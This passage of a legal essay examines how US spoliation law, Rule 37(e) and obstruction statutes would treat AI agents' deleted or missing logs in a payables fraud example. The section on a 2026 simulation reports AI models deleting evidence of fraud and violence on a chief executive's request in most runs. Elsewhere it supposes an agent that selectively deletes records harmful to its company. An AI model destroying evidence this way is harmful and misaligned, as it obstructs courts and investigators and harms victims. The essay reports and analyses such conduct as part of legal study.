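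The committee's main argument is that losing a trace suggests it was harmful to the vendor only if the vendor destroyed it deliberately. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the trace was harmful. A 30-day timer deletes harmful and harmless traces alike, so the chance is still 50% after deletion. But if vendors deliberately destroy 20% of harmful traces and 1% of the others, the chance that a deliberately destroyed trace was harmful is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%.

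The argument is sound for a timer. It is weaker for a generally careless company, because one that neglects its logs may also neglect its payment checks. A missing log would then be some evidence against the company, though probably not much.

The other argument for the change was cost. In *A Safe Harbor from Spoliation Sanctions*, Gross argues that fear of sanctions makes potential litigants keep far more data than they need to, at a cost to themselves and to society. Large companies and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce campaigned for the change on similar grounds, according to ProPublica's *How Corporate Lawyers Made It Harder to Punish Companies*. They also complained that standards varied across the country, which was a problem for companies that could be sued anywhere.

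Shira Scheindlin, the retired judge who decided *Zubulake IV*, told ProPublica that it is "logically impossible" to show how losing information you can't see has harmed you. That is a little too strong, since the committee left judges free to decide which side must prove or disprove prejudice. But some courts require nearly what she describes. In the dispute over The New York Times's ChatExplorer logs, the judge relied on an earlier decision that, as Kilpatrick explains, requires the complaining party to show that the lost material would "affirmatively support" its claim.

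ProPublica also describes how the rule change helped CKB168 Holdings, which the SEC had accused of running a pyramid scheme that cost investors $200 million. In 2015 a magistrate judge found that the company's failure to preserve data "far exceeded mere negligence" and decided to tell the jury to assume the data was unfavourable to the company. Two months later, she withdrew the penalty because of the new rule. Five defendants later pleaded guilty to criminal charges or were convicted of them.

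The committee seems right about what the careless loss of a log proves, but its critics have the better argument about deterrence. A company that risks little by losing a log has less reason to preserve it.

### How often judges impose sanctions

Sanctions were rare even under the old rule. In *Motions for Sanctions Based Upon Spoliation of Evidence in Civil Cases*, Lee (2011) searched the records of 131,992 federal cases filed in 2007 and 2008. A party raised spoliation in a motion in 209 of them, or 0.15%. Judges granted 27 of the 95 sanctions motions they decided, including 20 of the 58 that involved electronic evidence. When they imposed a sanction over electronic evidence, they gave an adverse inference instruction 57% of the time.

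The disputes also arise late. Spoliation was first mentioned an average of 513 days after filing, about twice as long as the average civil case lasts, so many cases that involve a missing log will settle before a judge looks at the loss. Lee adds that fear of sanctions could still be rational, because a small chance of losing the whole case may matter a great deal to a company.

ProPublica reviewed about 900 federal cases for its before-and-after comparison.

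| Penalty requested | Share granted in 2014 | Share granted in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse instruction or judgment | 51% | 19% |
| Other penalties, mostly fines | 76% | 38% |

The fall is large, and the new rule may have had a bigger effect than the table shows. Some plaintiffs' lawyers said they had stopped filing such motions, and if they dropped their weakest ones, the share granted should have risen. But companies may also have become better at preserving data over those years, and comparing two years can't separate these causes. The 2014 percentages are much higher than Lee's, perhaps because published decisions overrepresent successful motions. Lee noticed the same gap between his own figures and an earlier study of published orders.

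Logikcull's *How rule revisions and growing expertise are "de-risking" eDiscovery* reports a similar trend in 684 opinions from 2012 to 2018. Logikcull says that judges have denied 76% of motions "in whole or in part" since 2016, a figure that includes motions they partly granted. The company helped ProPublica with its research, so this is not fully independent confirmation. It also sells software to companies that want to handle evidence themselves.

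Parties still argue in court over lost evidence. Cimplifi's *Know When to Hold Em* (2025) cites a legal database that recorded 326 cases with spoliation disputes in 2024.

### Three cases about automatic deletion

No reported decision seems to have applied Rule 37(e) to an AI agent's lost logs. The closest precedents involve video and chat systems that automatically delete recordings or messages after a set time.

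In the Ninth Circuit's *Gregory v. State of Montana* (2024), Carrie Gregory said a probation officer had injured her arm in a car park in May 2020. A surveillance camera recorded the encounter. Her lawyer asked for the footage four days later, and an official assumed the system kept it for 30 days, when it kept it for only 17. The official couldn't copy the footage to a disc at first because somebody had misplaced the burner's power cord, and when he bought a new one, the files were too large. By the time he tried a flash drive, the system had deleted the original, leaving only a poor recording made on a phone.

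The trial judge found the state reckless and told the jury to treat excessive force as proven, and the jury awarded Gregory $75,000. The appeals court reversed because recklessness is not intent, and held that a judge can't avoid Rule 37(e) by relying on a court's general power to punish misconduct. The payables company could easily make the same mistake about its vendor's timer.

Google fared worse after a timer it controlled deleted employees' chats. Several states and the games company Epic had accused Google of monopolising the market for Android apps. Google let each employee under the litigation hold decide which internal chats to save, and chats disappeared after 24 hours unless someone changed the setting. According to Winston & Strawn's *Ephemeral Messaging and Permanent Consequences*, Google did nothing to check whether employees were saving relevant chats. In 2023 the judge found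 that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the lawsuit, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees for the motion. *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement* (Allman, 2024) explains that the judge later let jurors infer that the chats were unfavourable to Google but declined to end the case over them.

Courts don't always penalize a party for failing to suspend automatic deletion. EDRM's *No Sanctions for Breach of Duty to Preserve Video* (2025) describes *Hobson*, in which the defendants never suspended automatic deletion of their surveillance footage. The judge rejected their excuse that the system was operating as usual, but imposed no sanctions because the loss had not prejudiced the other side.

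The Montana and Google cases differ in how people responded to automatic deletion. The Montana officials tried to save the footage but failed, while Google knew that chats were being deleted and could have changed the setting for everyone under the litigation hold.

### The payables records, lost in four ways

The table shows how the federal rule would probably treat four versions of the $48,000 case.

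| What happened | Does Rule 37(e) apply? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's timer deleted its trace | Perhaps, if the company controlled the trace and did too little to save it | Nothing, or mild measures |
| The company never enabled logging | No, because it lost nothing | No sanction |
| An employee deleted the company's log | Yes, if no adequate copy survives | Severe measures if the employee meant to deprive the supplier of it |
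| The company's agent deleted the log while tidying files | Yes, if the company failed to take reasonable steps and no copy survives | Mild measures, unless a person intended the loss |

If the vendor's timer deletes the trace on day 30, the company's letters and calls to the vendor should count as reasonable steps. If the company never contacted the vendor, the dispute will be about whether it had control of the trace. The law firm McGuireWoods writes in its blog, Subject to Inquiry, that a court may well find control where a customer has the practical ability to ask a vendor to suspend deletion. That would be a broad test, since almost any customer can ask. The blog adds that courts don't appear to have decided which steps are reasonable for AI records.

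Losing the trace may not prejudice the supplier much, because it mainly has to prove that it delivered the goods and was not paid. The company needs the trace more, for its own claim against the vendor. If the vendor received a letter threatening that claim and then knowingly let the timer delete the trace, a judge could infer intent from its inaction, as the judge did with Google.

If the company never enabled logging, Rule 37(e) does not apply, because no log existed to be lost. The supplier can still point out at trial that there is no log, and can probably argue that it was careless to let an agent change bank details without one. It is less clear how a court would treat the company's failure to log after day 20, given the older case about data in a server's working memory.

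Suppose a payables clerk deletes the day 0 log on day 22. The company had a duty to keep the log and could have locked it, so it probably failed to take reasonable steps. The supplier's lawyer would then have to find out why the clerk deleted it. Deleting the log to defeat the supplier's claim meets the intent test in Rule 37(e), but hiding a mistake from a manager may not, because the test is whether the clerk meant to deprive an opponent of the log in the lawsuit.

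Judges often attribute an employee's intent to the company. Allman cites *GN Netcom v. Plantronics*, in which an executive deleted emails and urged others to do the same, and the company wouldn't pay a small fee for an expert to assess the damage. The judge told jurors they could presume that the lost emails would have helped GN Netcom. Such an adverse inference doesn't always decide a case, and the jurors still found for Plantronics. An appeals court later ordered a new trial over excluded expert testimony.

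In other cases, the fault was spread across the organisation. One court found intent because Target had failed to instruct employees properly, and another because several employees of the railway company CSX had been "stunningly derelict". Those decisions come close to punishing severe negligence. In 2023, a court in Maryland took a narrower view and found no intent, because inattention was "just as likely" to explain why someone had approved the deletion.

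### Whose intent counts when an agent deletes?

In the last version, the company forgets to remove the payables agent's power to delete. On day 25, the agent deletes old files to free disk space, including the day 0 log. The judge could let the jury hear about the deletion, or stop the company's witnesses from describing what the log contained. Whether the judge can do more depends on whose intent counts, which courts don't yet seem to have decided.

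A court could treat the agent like an employee and attribute its purpose to the company. In this example, the company would escape an adverse inference because the agent deleted the log to free disk space. If the agent had written in its reasoning that it was deleting the log to protect the company from the supplier, the company would be in serious trouble. But such text is unreliable evidence of why an agent acted, and a company could avoid the problem by not storing it. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, also treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a judge would have little legal basis for attributing intent to a program.

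A court could look instead for a person who intended the loss, such as a supervisor who told the agent on day 21 to "clean up" the supplier's files. This fits the existing cases much better. Judges already infer intent from the timing and method of a deletion, the reason some evidence survived, and the lack of a credible explanation. In *Skanska v. Bagelheads*, an appeals court upheld a finding of intent because only bad faith seemed to explain why a company had gone seven months without trying to save phone data. A supervisor who knows that an agent is deleting relevant logs and leaves it running is in a similar position. But under this approach, managers might avoid finding out what their agents delete.

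The remaining answer is that nobody had the required intent, so the agent is like the timer in *Gregory*. This is right for an agent that deletes every file over a certain age. It works less well for an agent told generally to protect the company from liability, because that agent might delete harmful records and keep helpful ones. The missing records would then probably be unfavourable, as if a person had chosen them, even though nobody had thought about the lawsuit.

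The rule refers to a "party" that acted with intent, so courts will most likely look for a human who had that intent. They should still treat selective deletion as evidence of what the people who configured the agent wanted. If the agent deleted only the files that would have hurt the company, the company's managers should have to explain the agent's instructions. They may have an innocent explanation, for example that the company's spam filter had already marked the fraudster's emails for removal.

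### The simulation of a corporate cover-up

Agents sometimes destroy evidence when someone asks them to. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) had 16 AI models monitor staff messages at a fictional bank. An employee found evidence of fraud, told a colleague that he would confront the chief executive and then inform federal investigators, and later wrote that he was bleeding in the basement. The chief executive told the agent that the employee had been "taken care of" permanently and asked it to delete the employee's messages.

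Rivasseau ran this scenario ten times with each model and classified the 160 responses by hand. The agents deleted evidence in 105 of them, about 66%. Seven models deleted it in all ten runs, and four never did. In most of the 105 cases, the model's text acknowledged the fraud or the violence before the deletion.

These results don't show how often ordinary agents destroy evidence. Rivasseau instructed the models to keep the bank profitable and delete suspicious messages to protect it from civil or criminal liability. He added the part about liability after an early model gave that reason on its own. He used one dramatic scenario, and the experiments date from January 2026, several generations of models ago. Models may also have recognised the test. When he asked the four that always refused whether they were in an evaluation, two usually said they were, but the question may have prompted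 that answer.

The legal question in his scenario would also be easy, because the chief executive asked for the deletion and plainly wanted to hide the evidence. A better test for Rule 37(e) would give the agent the general instruction without the chief executive's request.

### Destroying records as a crime

Sarbanes-Oxley created section 1519 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code after Arthur Andersen's shredding. The section makes it a crime to knowingly destroy, alter, conceal or falsify a record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation or the proper administration of a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. It also covers federal bankruptcy cases. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

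The law applies even if no investigation has started, because it covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" one. Agent logs are used to record information, and the Supreme Court found in *Yates v. United States* (2015) that Congress was concerned with objects used to record or preserve information. The Court therefore overturned the conviction of a fisherman who had thrown undersized fish overboard.

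Section 1519 doesn't cover every private lawsuit. It probably applies if the clerk deletes the log to hinder the FBI, which investigates payment frauds of this kind, but probably not if the clerk deletes it only to defeat the supplier's claim. A related law, section 1512(c), makes it a crime to corruptly destroy a record to keep it out of an official proceeding, including a federal court case.

Neither law punishes a company for forgetting to turn off a deletion timer. The Andersen case shows why state of mind matters. A jury convicted the firm under an older law. In 2005, after the firm had largely ceased to operate, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the trial judge had not required jurors to find that Andersen's staff knew they were doing wrong.

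An AI agent can't commit either crime, because it isn't a legal person. Prosecutors would need to identify a person who had the required intent. They could then also charge the company if that person was acting within their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. A manager who uses an agent to destroy a log is as liable as one who deletes it personally, because federal law treats someone who wilfully causes a criminal act as having committed it.

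### Do the rules reward companies for logging less?

In a civil lawsuit, a company that never made a log is often safer than one that made a log and lost it. It also has no log for the other side's lawyers to read. Whether the company is better off without a log depends on what the log would have contained.

In a hypothetical example, two companies each face a $48,000 claim. The careful company expects that its log would usually clear it, while the careless one expects that its log would prove it at fault. Their chances of losing are invented.

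| Situation | Chance of losing | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Careful company with a log | 20% | $9,600 |
| Careless company with a log | 60% | $28,800 |
| Either company without a log | 50% | $24,000 |
| Either company without a log, if courts presumed it was at fault | 90% | $43,200 |

Under the present rules, keeping a log leaves the careful company $14,400 better off and the careless company $4,800 worse off. The companies whose agents most need watching therefore have the least incentive to keep logs. The careless company still has some reason to keep one, because without a record it can't easily recover its money from the vendor, satisfy an auditor or find a fault in its own agent.

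If a statute required companies to log agent actions, a missing log would itself be a violation, and a regulator could punish it without waiting for a lawsuit. The statute would have less effect on how courts apply Rule 37(e) because, according to the committee's notes, breaching another record-keeping duty doesn't prove that a party failed to take reasonable steps in a particular case. Lawmakers who want a missing log to count against a company in court would therefore have to write that into the statute.

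US employment law already does something similar when employers fail to keep the time records that federal law requires. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), the Supreme Court held that a worker who has proved that some work went unpaid can establish the hours by reasonable inference, so that the employer doesn't benefit from its failure to keep records. The employer then has to produce better evidence or disprove the inference.

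The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets courts presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. But the defendant only has to disclose evidence it has at its disposal, so the rule doesn't clearly apply when no log was made. The directive also gives a right to compensation to individuals, not companies, so it wouldn't help the supplier.

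A presumption against companies without logs could bring back the over-preservation that the 2015 amendment was meant to reduce, and it could conflict with privacy laws that require deletion. People with weak claims might sue small companies because those companies had poor records. Companies could also respond by keeping minimal logs that record an approval but not who gave it.

Most of these problems are smaller if the duty covers only actions that move money or change other people's records, and if the law names the required fields. The company should also be able to rebut the presumption, for example by proving that a fire destroyed its servers or by producing the bank's records. Legal costs are harder to reduce. By the earlier estimate, reviewing 12,000 log entries would cost $148,800, three times the value of the claim. A careless company might still prefer to keep no log and pay the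 supplier, unless judges let the supplier's lawyers see only the few entries about its account.
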